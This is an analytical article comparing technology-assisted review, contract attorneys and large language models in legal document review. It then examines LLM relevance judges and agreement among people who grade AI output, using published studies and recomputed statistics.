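3. The team estimated how quickly relevant documents thinned out as the scores fell, and submitted the number of documents that should give the highest F1.

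A person judged every document that Waterloo submitted as responsive, but the software in effect rejected hundreds of thousands of documents that nobody read. The work took 118 hours, or about 30 hours per request. At 50 documents an hour, a typical target for contract reviewers, reading all 836,165 emails and attachments would take about 16,700 hours.

Nobody read the whole collection, so Grossman and Cormack used the first-pass codes for TREC's sample to estimate how the same reviewers would have done on all of it. They scored both the manual and the technology-assisted reviews against the final codes, after the topic authorities had ruled on appeals.

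| Request | Read by TAR team | Recall: TAR | Recall: manual | Precision: TAR | Precision: manual | F1: TAR | F1: manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 6,145 | 78% | 76% | 91% | 5% | 84% | 10% |
| Accounting standard | 12,646 | 67% | 80% | 88% | 27% | 76% | 40% |
| Financial forecasts | 4,369 | 87% | 25% | 69% | 13% | 77% | 17% |
| Document destruction (H5) | 20,000 | 76% | 37% | 84% | 26% | 80% | 30% |
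| Football | 34,446 | 76% | 79% | 91% | 89% | 83% | 84% |
| Average | 15,521 | 77% | 59% | 85% | 32% | 80% | 36% |

The TAR teams read 1.9% of the collection on average. Their lead in precision and F1 was very unlikely to be due to chance, but their lead in average recall was not statistically significant. TAR had much higher recall on two requests, and the differences on the other three could have been due to chance.

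On the football request, manual review did as well as TAR on every measure. Football is easy to recognize, but there is also an arithmetical reason. The published scores imply roughly how many documents fit each request, and how often the manual reviewers accepted a document that didn't fit:

| Request | First-pass reviewers | Responsive documents | Share of collection | Non-responsive documents wrongly accepted |
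|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | Law students | 2,500 | 0.3% | 4% |
| Accounting standard | Law students | 11,500 | 1.4% | 3% |
| Financial forecasts | Professionals | 2,200 | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Document destruction | Professionals | 3,300 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Football | Professionals | 27,700 | 3.3% | 0.3% |

The professionals who reviewed documents for football were only slightly better at rejecting irrelevant ones than those who reviewed for forecasts and document destruction. But football came up about ten times as often, so wrongly accepted documents made up a much smaller share of all the documents accepted. If document destruction had been as common as football, its reviewers would have had a precision of about 75% instead of 26%, with the same error rates.

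This doesn't explain the 63% of document-destruction material that reviewers missed. Rarity may have contributed there too. Grossman and Cormack cite research showing that people searching images for a target miss it more often when targets are rare.

### Was it a fair comparison?

A US court first approved technology-assisted review in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012). Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2020) say in *Humans Against the Machines* that the decision relied heavily on the TREC comparison and the Verizon study. They argue that courts and commentators have read far too much into both.

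One complaint is that Grossman and Cormack chose which teams to study after seeing the scores. Of the 11 teams that took part in 2009, they chose H5 and Waterloo, which had the best scores on their requests, as the two most likely to show that TAR can improve on manual review. To allow for this, they multiplied their p-values by 11, and the results were still overwhelmingly significant. This corrects for the chance that the two teams scored well by luck, but their results still don't show how well a typical team would do.

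Keeling and colleagues point out that the 24 submissions averaged 41% recall and 51% precision. Four of these were for the request about financial analysts, and the organizers considered the scores for that request unreliable. Leaving those four out raises the averages to 49% and 55%. Even then, average recall was lower than the 59% estimated for manual reviewers, although average precision was higher than theirs.

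Waterloo's later results also suggest that a good method isn't enough. In 2009, one person made all the team's judgments. In 2010, the team worked without that person and made far fewer judgments, and its F1 scores on three new requests were 4%, 28% and 23%.

Keeling and colleagues also object that people helped the software. Waterloo's team had judged every document it submitted, so there is no way to tell how much of its precision came from the program. Grossman and Cormack did not claim to have tested software alone, and they write that neither process involves "the naïve application of technology absent human judgment". They compared a few people who used software to decide what to read with a larger group who read whatever they were given.

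The estimates for manual review are less certain than the table suggests. TREC sampled lightly from the documents that no team had chosen, so one of these could count up to 150 times as much as another document. William Webber's *Re-examining the Effectiveness of Manual Review* (2011), which Keeling and colleagues summarize, examines this effect. The law students' precision for prepaid commodity deals was 41% on the sample itself, but 5% when extrapolated to the full collection.

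The lower figure is closer to what a full review would produce, because most documents in real collections are irrelevant. But it depends on a small number of heavily weighted codes, which the teams could appeal and the reviewers could not defend. The authority also knew that each appeal came from a TAR team. In 2010, TREC stopped telling the authorities which documents teams had appealed, and only 38% of appeals succeeded, compared with well over three-quarters in 2009. Some of the 2009 reversals may have depended on how well a team argued its case.

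Grossman and Cormack think the comparison, if anything, favored manual review. The sample contained a higher share of relevant documents than the full collection, and reviewers might have become bored and careless if they had read everything. The reviewers also had more detailed guidelines than the teams. On the accounting request, for instance, the guidelines named the transactions and companies involved, which the teams had to identify themselves.

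Webber also found that the reviewers were very uneven. For each request, he removed those whose share of "relevant" codes differed significantly from the median and gave their work to the others. This generally improved the manual results on every request except football, where reviewers were already doing well. He concluded that the first-pass review had lacked the quality control of a proper professional project. A manager could run the same check during a real review because it doesn't require knowing the right answers. However, an unusual share may only mean that a reviewer had an unusual batch. Webber still thought his re-analysis broadly confirmed the original result.

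On some requests, the best individual reviewers beat the best TAR team on both recall and precision. The 2012 OrcaTec blog post *On Some Selected Search Secrets* argues that this doesn't show the reviewers were more skilled. Each reviewer usually judged only one batch of about 500 documents, which may have been easy. Reviewers also started with perfect scores, which appeals could only lower.

Chance alone would make some reviewers look exceptional. If 14 reviewers each had a true recall of 70% and each reviewed a batch with 50 responsive documents, the best of their 14 scores would average about 81%.

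OrcaTec, which sold this kind of software, adds that the practical question is whether TAR does as well as the reviewers law firms actually hire. Keeling and colleagues would rather see TAR compared with people who read the results of a keyword search, because hardly anyone reads every document any more.

### The Verizon software

The Verizon study tested software as well as people. Two legal service companies each used their own system to classify the documents, and the researchers compared the results with the original attorneys' codes. The agreement figures for the two systems follow from their published recall and precision:

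| Compared with the original attorneys | Recall | Precision | F1 | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A (people) | 49% | 20% | 28% | 76% | 0.16 |
| Team B (people) | 53% | 18% | 27% | 72% | 0.15 |
| System C | 46% | 27% | 34% | 83% | 0.25 |
| System D | 53% | 29% | 38% | 84% | 0.29 |

The systems agreed with the original attorneys more often than the new human teams did. Raw agreement exaggerates the difference, because the systems accepted about 16% or 17% of documents, while the human teams accepted 24% and 29%. But the systems also had higher kappas, so accepting fewer documents doesn't fully explain their lead.

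One of the two companies had trained its system on the adjudicated labels from Teams A and B, so the researchers couldn't use those labels as the gold standard and used the original attorneys' codes instead. Keeling and colleagues treat the training labels as an unfair advantage. The advantage was probably smaller than it sounds, because the systems were scored on matching the original attorneys' decisions, which the labels didn't reveal.

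Grossman and Cormack call the result inconclusive for another reason. Changing the gold standard moved Team A's F1 from 28% to 68%, a far bigger difference than any between people and software.

The study's more modest argument was that if courts accept manual review as reasonable, they should also accept software that agrees with one manual review as closely as a second manual review would. This argument doesn't require anyone to know the right answers, but for the same reason it can't show that either method is good.

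### Using software to find likely mistakes

*Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (Cormack and Grossman, 2017) describes a collection that one expert had read in full. Roger Christman, Virginia's Senior State Records Archivist, had sorted 401,960 emails from Governor Tim Kaine's administration as part of his job. He first picked out the emails the state had to preserve because of legal action over the shooting at Virginia Tech. He then decided which of the others were archival records, and which of those records should stay restricted.

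More than two years later, he judged a sample of 2,798 emails again without seeing his earlier answers. His two sets of answers overlapped by 81% for the legal hold, 60% for archival records and 64% for restricted records. Two months later, he made a third judgment on each email where his first two answers differed. The gold standard was the answer he gave both times or, if he had changed his mind, his third answer.

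The researchers then simulated a TAR review. A continuous active learning program chose which emails to review, and the researchers used Christman's original answers as the reviewer's judgments. As a reviewer works down the program's ranking, the number of relevant emails found rises steeply at first and then flattens out. The program detected this bend, called the *knee*, and continued well past it before stopping.

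The ranking also helped find likely human errors. An email was suspicious if it ranked before the knee but the reviewer had rejected it, or if it ranked after the knee but the reviewer had accepted it. Only these emails got a second review, for which the simulation used Christman's later answers.

| Decision | Recall: reading everything | Recall: TAR with second look | Precision: reading everything | Precision: TAR with second look | Judgments: reading everything | Judgments: TAR with second look |
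|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal hold | 97% | 96% | 91% | 96% | 401,960 | 40,522 |
| Archival record | 89% | 90% | 84% | 89% | 381,819 | 332,410 |
| Restricted record | 98% | 95% | 75% | 80% | 146,594 | 38,048 |

Precision was about five points higher with technology-assisted review (TAR), and the small difference in average recall was not significant. TAR cut the work by 90% for the legal hold but by only 13% for archival records, because Christman had classified 38% of those emails as records and a reviewer would still have to read all of those records.

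Christman's answers trained the program, corrected its results and supplied most of the gold standard, so any quirk in his judgment that persisted over the two years counted as correct. The full manual review also had no second check, so it is hard to say whether the software or the extra checking improved precision.

Another experiment in the same paper separates these effects. Cormack and Grossman repeated the simulation with the 49 topics from Voorhees's study, which let them use a different person for each role. One assessor acted as the reviewer, another took the second look, and the judgments of the topic's primary assessor served as the standard.

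| Average per topic | Recall | Precision | F1 | Documents judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One assessor reading everything | 57% | 69% | 63% | 567,528 |
| One assessor with TAR | 55% | 81% | 62% | 22,911 |
| TAR with a second look | 64% | 82% | 69% | 23,662 |

TAR alone cut the reading by 96% and left F1 almost unchanged. Having a second assessor review the most doubtful documents then raised recall by nine points and F1 by seven, with only about 750 more judgments per topic. The second assessor didn't need to be better than the first. If both are usually right, second opinions on these documents will correct more errors than they add.

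A program that learns from reviewers' judgments could repeat their mistakes on the documents that nobody reads. OrcaTec's post warns of "garbage in – garbage out", but Cormack and Grossman found that poor feedback hardly affected their program. On one topic, the first assessor's recall was only 34% and the second's was 59%, but the program found relevant documents about equally well with either one's judgments. A reviewer who misses documents at random still gives the program plenty of typical examples, but always rejecting one kind of relevant document would probably do more harm, because the program could learn to rank that kind low.

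Both experiments were simulations that reused judgments people had already made. Reviewers might judge the same documents differently when the software shows them the ones most likely to be relevant first. Cormack and Grossman cite evidence that people become less likely to call a document relevant when they see a higher proportion of relevant ones. Cormack and Grossman also had a professional stake in the outcome, since the stopping rule was their own and the program was much like the one Cormack had used at TREC.

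### Do lawyers improve what the software selects?

Keeling and colleagues use predictive coding in almost all their cases. Their experiment tested whether attorneys should read the documents it selects before handing them over.

The case involved more than 10 million documents. The researchers trained a model on 9,359 of them and set a cutoff that would find 75% of the responsive documents. About 80.7% of the documents above the cutoff were responsive. A team of reviewers then read every document above the cutoff, following a protocol that subject-matter experts had written. In a sample of 1,602 of those documents, the reviewers kept 1,384 and rejected 218. The experts, who judged without seeing the reviewers' codes, agreed with 161 of the rejections and thought the other 57 documents were responsive.

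Keeling and colleagues report that this process achieved a precision of 96.4%. They added the 1,384 kept documents to the 161 correct rejections and divided by 1,602. But precision should count only the documents that the reviewers kept. The calculation also assumes that all 1,384 kept documents were responsive, and the published results include no expert verdict on them.

The model's own precision allows a better estimate:

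| In the sample of 1,602 | Responsive | Not responsive | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by the model | 1,293 | 309 | 81% | 75% |
| Kept by the reviewers | 1,236 | 148 | 89% | 72% |

On this estimate, the reviewers removed about half of the irrelevant documents, along with 4% of the responsive ones. Precision improved by about nine points and recall fell by about three. That trade may be worthwhile when an irrelevant document could reveal something confidential. The review is also expensive, since by these figures attorneys read more than four million documents.

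The paper's subtitle refers to reaffirming "the superiority of human attorneys", but the experiment didn't include a review by attorneys alone. Its results support having people check what the software selects, as Waterloo did in 2009.

The four researchers have mixed interests. Keeling is a partner at a large law firm, Chhatwal is a lawyer at AT&T, and the other two work for a company that consults on data analytics and legal technology. Law firms can bill companies like AT&T for attorneys' time.

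The choice of software matters too. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology Assisted Review* (2024) tested a TAR provider's tool in a real lawsuit, with trained barristers as reviewers. The tool did worse than continuous active learning on every measure. The provider also recommended checking the results with an *elusion test*, in which people read a sample of the documents the software rejected to estimate how many responsive ones it missed. The resulting recall estimates were inconsistent and improbably high.

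An invented example shows how this can happen. The software selects 1,500 responsive documents and rejects 98,000 others, of which 1% are responsive. It has therefore missed 980, and its true recall is 60%. A sample of 400 rejected documents should contain about four responsive ones, but it could easily contain one or seven:

| Responsive documents in the sample | Estimated number missed | Estimated recall |
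|---|---|---|
| 1 | 245 | 86% |
| 4 | 980 | 60% |
| 7 | 1,715 | 47% |

The people who read the sample can also overlook responsive documents, which makes the estimate too high. A small percentage of responsive documents among the rejects may sound reassuring even when the software has missed 40% of all responsive documents.

### What "better than manual review" means

In all these studies, people supplied both the answers that trained or guided the software and the answers used to score it. When TAR "beats" manual review, its results are closer than the reviewers' to what one authority eventually decided. That agreement is what counts in a lawsuit, but it doesn't show that the software understands the documents better than the reviewers do.

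Errors in the standard affected the 2009 scores even more than H5's score in 2008. Cormack and Grossman note that for four of the 2009 requests, the estimated recall of the best submission rose from below 20% in the draft results to about 80% in the final ones. They attribute the rise mainly to appeals, which removed documents that first-pass reviewers had wrongly accepted.

Errors in the standard can also favor the software if the person who trained it later scores it. In a fairer test, the authority would judge a random sample of each side's results, including documents on which both sides agreed, without knowing which side chose which documents. The authority's test answers would also stay out of the training data. None of the studies met all these conditions. The experiment with Voorhees's topics came closest to separating training from scoring. In that experiment, software combined with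 one reviewer was about as accurate as that reviewer alone.

Recall and precision also give every document equal weight. Keeling and colleagues cite a survey of major cases that went to trial in 2008, in which companies handed over nearly five million pages on average, but lawyers marked only 4,772 of them, about one in a thousand, as exhibits. A review could find 80% of the responsive documents and still miss most of the ones that would have mattered at trial.

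## How do large language models compare with contract and senior lawyers?

Most of the software in those comparisons learned what was responsive from documents that people had already coded. A large language model can start from written instructions instead, as a contract reviewer does. In most studies so far, models found more of the responsive documents than contract reviewers did, but also accepted more documents that senior lawyers rejected.

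### Working from a protocol

Omrani, Yang and colleagues, in *Beyond the Bar*, describe a system that uses OpenAI's GPT-4:

1. Senior lawyers write a review protocol, as they would for human reviewers.
2. The system copies the parts that define responsiveness, along with the important names and terms, into a prompt. It leaves out instructions for other tasks, such as spotting privileged documents.
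3. The model gets this prompt with one document at a time. It has to cite passages that suggest the document is responsive, give reasons for and against, and choose a score, normally from 1 (not responsive) to 4 (very responsive).
4. The researchers convert the score into a yes-or-no answer, with 2 or higher counting as responsive.

TAR needs many more human decisions than a language model does. Waterloo's team judged about 62,500 documents at TREC 2009. A TAR program can make errors when reviewers code documents carelessly, and a language model can make them when its protocol is vague.

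Lawyers usually test the prompt on a sample and revise it. In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Redgrave tested aiR, a Relativity product, on 50 documents from a closed investigation. Its answers conflicted with the original attorneys' codes on six documents, and two managers of the original review sided with aiR on five of those. But aiR was also treating some common industry terms as signs of responsiveness, so the lawyers added to the prompt that these terms weren't enough by themselves. They tested another 50 documents and revised the prompt once more before the main trial.

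### GPT-4 in a live lawsuit

Omrani and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the contract attorneys on a US lawsuit. GPT-4 had only the first version of the protocol, while the attorneys could learn about the case as they went along. Senior attorneys then ruled on 547 documents, and the researchers used these rulings to estimate results for the 118,534 documents that the contract attorneys had coded. The published sample counts also give several measures that the paper leaves out:

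| Compared with the senior attorneys | Contract attorneys | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of documents marked responsive | 27% | 72% |
| Recall | 55% | 96% |
| Precision | 91% | 60% |
| F1 | 68% | 74% |
| Raw agreement | 77% | 70% |
| Kappa | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Sensitivity (*d*′) | 1.8 | 1.7 |

GPT-4 did better by F1, and the contract attorneys did better by raw agreement and kappa. They were almost equally good at telling responsive documents from unresponsive ones, and differed mainly in their thresholds. The senior attorneys would have marked about 45% of the documents responsive. By that standard, the contract attorneys were too strict and GPT-4 was far too lenient. GPT-4 was too lenient partly because the researchers' cutoff counted documents with a score of 2 as responsive, although that score meant only "borderline responsive".

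A lawyer who worries most about missing responsive documents might still prefer GPT-4. But it selected about 85,000 documents, and about 34,000 of those were not responsive. Someone would have to read everything it selected or risk handing over material that the other side had no right to see.

The contract attorneys' low recall depends heavily on one group of 90 documents, which they had rejected and GPT-4 had accepted. The senior attorneys called 38 of these responsive, and those 38 represent about 23,000 documents, or 44% of all the responsive material. The senior attorneys could see GPT-4's output and the contract attorneys' codes when they decided. If they were wrong to agree with GPT-4 on ten of the 38 because they had seen its output, the contract attorneys' true recall was 62% and GPT-4's true precision was 53%.

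### Two trials of a commercial tool

In the main trial by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, two attorneys who had led the original review judged 1,600 documents and found 559 responsive. The results for aiR, which was then using a 2024 OpenAI model, depended on what the lawyers did with its "borderline" category:

| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline documents rejected | 84% | 85% |
| Borderline documents accepted | 96% | 58% |

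(An advance version of the article gave recall as 89%, but the final counts work out to 84%.)

In June 2026, Keeling and other colleagues at Redgrave released a second study, which pitted aiR against a team of 24 people using Relativity's older active learning software. Both reviewed 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. A document was responsive only if it showed that someone had complied with, violated or recklessly disregarded US rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. One expert judged a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing the other answers and found 73 responsive. The published analyses give these results:

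| | 24 people with active learning | aiR |
|---|---|---|
| Documents accepted in the sample | 120 | 224 |
| Recall | 64% | 88% |
| Precision | 39% | 29% |
| Overlap with the expert | 32% | 27% |
| Human work | 1,123 hours | 18 hours |

Relativity argues that finding more responsive documents can justify the lower precision. In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) object that the two methods did different jobs. The older method produced a document only if the software selected it and a contract reviewer then accepted it, while nobody filtered aiR's selections.

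In the sample, the older software gave reviewers 71 of the 73 documents the expert considered responsive, but they accepted only 47. Nearly all the missing recall therefore came from reviewers disagreeing with the expert. If the same reviewers had also filtered aiR's selections, its recall would have dropped from 88% to about 60%.

Without any reviewers, the older software's recall would have been 97%. But it had selected 34,409 documents, more than three-quarters of the collection, and only about 9% of those would have been responsive, so the high recall is a poor argument for the software. A better argument is the performance of a method that Cormack and Grossman developed themselves. They trained it on 2,000 of the contract reviewers' codes, and it did about as well as aiR. Its overlap with the expert was 36%, slightly higher than the contract reviewers' own.

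aiR had the highest agreement with the expert when only its top two scores counted as responsive. This stricter setting raised the overlap from 27% to 42%, compared with 32% for the contract reviewers. On this one request, the model may have been closer than the reviewers to the expert's reading, although 73 responsive documents are too few for a precise comparison.

### When the expert changes his mind

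After the blind review, the researchers showed the expert aiR's reasons for accepting documents he had rejected. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that the expert looked at 151 close calls, changed ten to "responsive" and moved six more to "borderline". Counting those ten, he had missed at least 12% of the responsive documents the first time.

Cameron points out that the expert may have been persuaded rather than corrected. No second expert judged the ten documents, and nobody checked whether aiR's reasons could also change his mind about documents he had accepted. A simple control would be to show an expert well-written arguments for both answers, without saying which answer the model had chosen.

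The study also exposed a flaw in the usual quality check. The human team's sample of the documents it had set aside put its recall at 100%, while the expert's random sample put it at 64%. Cameron explains that the check couldn't detect responsive documents that reviewers had read and wrongly rejected. For a reliable estimate, someone other than the original reviewers has to judge a sample of all the documents that either the reviewers or the software rejected.

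### Contracts and invoices

*Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early comparison, tested contract review rather than discovery. Junior lawyers, outsourced reviewers and several models checked each of ten procurement contracts from the United States and New Zealand against a list of standards and said which clauses were relevant. The gold standard was the majority view of a group of senior lawyers.

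| | Recall on issues | Precision on issues | F1 on issues | F1 on locating clauses | Minutes per contract | Cost per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior lawyers | 85% | 88% | 86% | 67% | 56 | $74.26 |
| Outsourced reviewers | 82% | 93% | 87% | 77% | 201 | $36.85 |
| GPT-4 (late 2023) | 91% | 84% | 87% | 69% | 4.7 | $0.25 |

The comparison used only ten contracts, so the differences in F1 scores for spotting issues mean very little. The models did cost much less, but the paper's headline saving of 99.97% compares junior lawyers with models that cost two cents a contract and were less accurate at spotting issues. The GPT-4 version in the table saved 99.7%.

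The senior lawyers were less consistent with one another than either of the other groups. Their Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency within a group, was 0.72, compared with 0.77 for the junior lawyers and 1 for the outsourced reviewers. Alpha tends to rise with the size of a group, so these scores aren't strictly comparable. Despite their perfect agreement, the outsourced reviewers missed 18% of the issues.

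A later test by the same company found a much bigger gap. In *Better Bill GPT*, Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues (2025) had models and people check legal invoices against billing rules. On individual lines, the best models reached an F1 of 81%, compared with 43% for the best group of people. The average cost per invoice was $4.27 for people and a few cents for models. The models may have done so well partly because billing rules are written down and leave less to legal strategy than a document request does.

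The trade publication ComplexDiscovery puts the price of AI review in discovery at 11 to 50 cents a document, compared with about $8.50 for Verizon's manual review. Cormack and Grossman couldn't say whether the results from Relativity's aiR were worth the money, because the company wouldn't tell them what it charges customers who exceed their allowance.

### Who ran the tests

Nearly everyone who has published these comparisons had something to gain. Onit, the company behind the contract and invoice studies, sells legal software. The researchers in the live lawsuit worked for Relativity, which was developing the system as a product, or for another company, Redgrave Data. Everlaw's *GenAI Document Review Surpasses Human Performance on Real World Litigation Data* reports that the company's own tool beat first-level reviewers on recall by 36% in the only one of four test cases that allowed a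 direct comparison.

Redgrave's second study is more useful because the firm gave its data to outside critics, Cormack and Grossman. They also have a stake, since they compared aiR with methods they had invented. But both sides agree on the basic counts and disagree mainly about which comparison is fair.

The models in the older tests are several generations out of date, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a current model would read a document. But newer models don't solve the problem of the gold standard, because no model can match two senior lawyers who would read the same request differently.

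### Can models judge search results?

Researchers who build search benchmarks also want to replace expensive human judgments. At TREC 2024, Upadhyay and colleagues ranked 75 search systems twice, once with human labels and once with labels from UMBRELA, a tool that asks a language model to grade relevance. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau:

tau = 1 − 2 × (share of pairs of systems that the two rankings put in opposite order)

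Tau was 0.89, so the rankings disagreed on only about 5.5% of pairs. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA's labels could replace fully manual ones for measuring systems' overall performance. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) reports that the correlations were lower on individual topics.

Rankings can match even when many of the labels don't. In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), Faggioli and colleagues used the older GPT-3.5 and got a tau of 0.86, but in their pilot study the model's kappa with human judges was only 0.26, about as low as the kappa between Verizon's Teams A and B. Voorhees had found the same pattern with human assessors.

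Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, argue that the overall rank correlation (tau) doesn't show whether a new system beats the best existing ones, which is what researchers care about most. Including weak systems raises tau because they are easy to tell from strong ones. Among the top 20 systems, tau was only 0.51, so the rankings disagreed on about a quarter of pairs.

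A second human judge might have done no better than the model, because the top systems are close together and people had judged only 27 queries. Human labels can also reorder systems that are close together. In *NormasTCU* (2026), a test on Brazilian legal norms, one person's labels moved the third-best system down to ninth. A fair test would compare the model's tau among the top systems with another person's.

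### When the judge is also a contestant

Clarke and Dietz's second objection is harder to answer. As Soboroff writes in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024), "Retrieval and evaluation are the same problem." A model that can grade documents can also rank them, so a developer could build the grader into a search system and get nearly perfect scores.

Clarke was on a team that tried this at TREC 2024. The team used a language model to judge the results of 15 preliminary searches and submitted the documents ranked by the model's judgments. This entry came fifth by UMBRELA's labels and 28th by human labels.

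Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every system used UMBRELA to reorder its results:

| Systems compared | Tau with human ranking, original systems | Tau after all systems use UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

After the reordering, twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 on UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 on human labels. The reordering improved the systems, even according to the human judges. UMBRELA was useful as part of a search system, but once every system included it, its labels made the systems look much better than they were.

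This can happen even if developers don't cheat, because a judge may favor systems that resemble it. Clarke and Dietz quote Balog and colleagues, who found "a clear and substantial bias in favor of LLM-based rankers" among model judges. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), Balog and colleagues still suggest using such judges to pick out promising systems, which people can then evaluate properly.

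A law firm would have the same problem if it used one model both to review documents and to estimate recall. If the model failed to recognize a responsive document, the firm would neither produce the document nor count it as missed when estimating recall.

### Consistent misreadings and shared errors

A model applies the same prompt to every document, so a misreading can affect the whole collection. Keeling, Mangum and colleagues also had aiR sort documents by issue, and one issue covered only the year 2023. The tool couldn't use the documents' date information. It found all 17 documents that belonged to the issue but also included 76 others, many from the wrong years. Running it again would probably have produced much the same mistakes.

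As with a single expert reviewer, there is no disagreement to reveal the problem. Testing a prompt on a small sample can also miss a misreading. If the misreading affects 2% of documents, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of including no affected documents.

Using a second model as a check only helps if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two models each get 100 out of 1,000 documents wrong:

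| | Independent errors | 80 errors in common |
|---|---|---|
| Documents both get wrong | 10 | 80 |
| Documents on which they disagree | 180 | 40 |
| Raw agreement | 82% | 96% |
| First model's errors that the second exposes | 90 | 20 |

Comparing the models in the second pair exposes only a fifth of the first model's errors, although their agreement on 96% of documents makes the pair look more reliable.

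There is little direct evidence on how often related models make the same errors in legal review. The live lawsuit provides limited indirect evidence, because Omrani and colleagues also tested GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. Among the documents that contract attorneys had rejected, GPT-4 accepted 63% and GPT-4 Turbo 51%, while the senior attorneys would have accepted only about a quarter. Both models were too lenient, so one would often have confirmed the other's mistakes. Their shared prompting strategy and cutoff could explain the leniency just as well as their common origin.

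The contract attorneys and GPT-4 made very different mistakes. Checking every document on which they disagreed would have caught about 87% of the contract attorneys' errors, as judged by the senior attorneys. But they disagreed on nearly half of the documents, so checking them all would have been expensive. The senior attorneys had also seen both answers, which may have made them less likely to question answers that matched.

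### What a court has accepted

In July 2026, a federal court in California let LinkedIn use aiR to make the final decisions on which documents were responsive. Peck (2026), in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, calls *Schulte v. LinkedIn* the first federal decision to accept this use of generative AI. Peck, the former judge who approved TAR in *Da Silva Moore*, quotes the order's description of aiR as "a form of technology-assisted review".

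The plaintiffs asked for error rates, estimates of how many responsive documents the review had missed, and the number of people checking the results. The court refused because they hadn't shown a specific deficiency in LinkedIn's process. It didn't rule that aiR was accurate, and the plaintiffs never challenged the use of aiR for final decisions. LinkedIn had said that people would check samples from each category of aiR's answers, but it didn't have to share the results. That makes it hard for the other side to discover a consistent misreading, since the evidence is mostly in documents it will never see.

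## How well do people who judge AI output agree, and what does disagreement do to the model?

Developers trained the language models in these trials partly on people's judgments of AI output. These people agree with each other about as well as document reviewers do, after correcting for chance. Random errors in their judgments mainly cost the developer money, because it has to collect more judgments. Errors that many of them share are worse, because the model learns them.

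### How often experts agree about AI answers

In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT team screened labellers for agreement. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that people judging chatbot answers agreed about 80% of the time, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026). Newer benchmarks have harder tasks and use expert judges.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark based on real work from 44 occupations. For 220 of its tasks, professionals compared unlabelled work by people and models, spending over an hour on each comparison. They agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time.

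The closest legal equivalent is *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which 51 practising lawyers judged answers to 30 legal tasks, such as analysing a court order or advising a client by email. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote every answer, and was prompted for excellent, good or intermediate work. When a lawyer compared two answers from different levels, their choice matched the majority of the other lawyers 66% of the time.

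HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, asks physicians whether an answer meets a stated criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. Nearly all cases had exactly two graders, and the graders disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), six legal experts attended a training session and then judged how well excerpts of technical documentation complied with the EU's AI Act, with three experts judging each excerpt. The benchmark reports Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works with more than two judges.

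| Source | Task | Raw agreement | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Choose the better piece of professional work | 71% | Kappa of at most about 0.42 |
| Yang and colleagues | Choose the better legal answer | 66%, with the majority of other lawyers | Not comparable |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Decide whether a medical answer meets a criterion | About 78% | Kappa of about 0.36 |
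| *AIReg-Bench* | Judge compliance with the AI Act | Not comparable | Alpha of 0.65 |

The kappas follow from the published figures. Physicians said "met" in 77% of their judgments, which puts chance agreement at 65%.

The 0.42 for GDPval assumes that both answers were equally common and there were no ties. The true figure is probably a little lower, because even the best model won or tied against the professional's work only 47.6% of the time. Graders who often favoured the professional would agree more than half the time by chance.

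The lawyers' 66% agreement is less impressive than it looks. They chose the answer of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, and each comparison of two quality levels on a task drew about 17 votes. If every vote had been random, with a 67% chance of favoring the better level, each lawyer would still have matched the majority of the others about 65% of the time.

### Why 73% can be better than 76%

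When people choose between two answers shown in random order, 73% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.46. In the Verizon study, where most documents were not responsive, Team A agreed with the original attorneys 76% of the time, but the kappa was only 0.16.

Even the same kappa would describe different problems in document review and in comparing AI answers. A document reviewer can easily reject hundreds of irrelevant documents, such as lunch menus, whereas somebody comparing two answers has to pick one even if they are equally good. Agreement between people comparing answers therefore depends on how different the answers are. Yang and colleagues tried several ways of producing better and worse answers and deliberately chose one that made the comparison harder. With that method, GPT-5.4 preferred the "excellent" answer to the "good" one 69 times out of 100. Some other methods, such as using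 models of different sizes, raised this kind of agreement to as much as 90%.

Many benchmarks don't give readers enough information to judge their labels. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how people and models grade open-ended legal answers, found several benchmarks that reported how well automated judges agreed with each other but not how well they agreed with people. Others published no agreement figures. One benchmark had validated its grading on three exam scripts, all of which had passed.

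A second expert doesn't always judge independently. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions from 182 professionals, one expert wrote each prompt and another reviewed and edited it. This review can improve the prompt, but it can't show whether the two would have reached the same answer on their own, because the second expert had already seen the first one's work.

### What random errors cost

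Suppose two labellers each pick the wrong answer with probability *e*, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = (1 − *e*)² + *e*²

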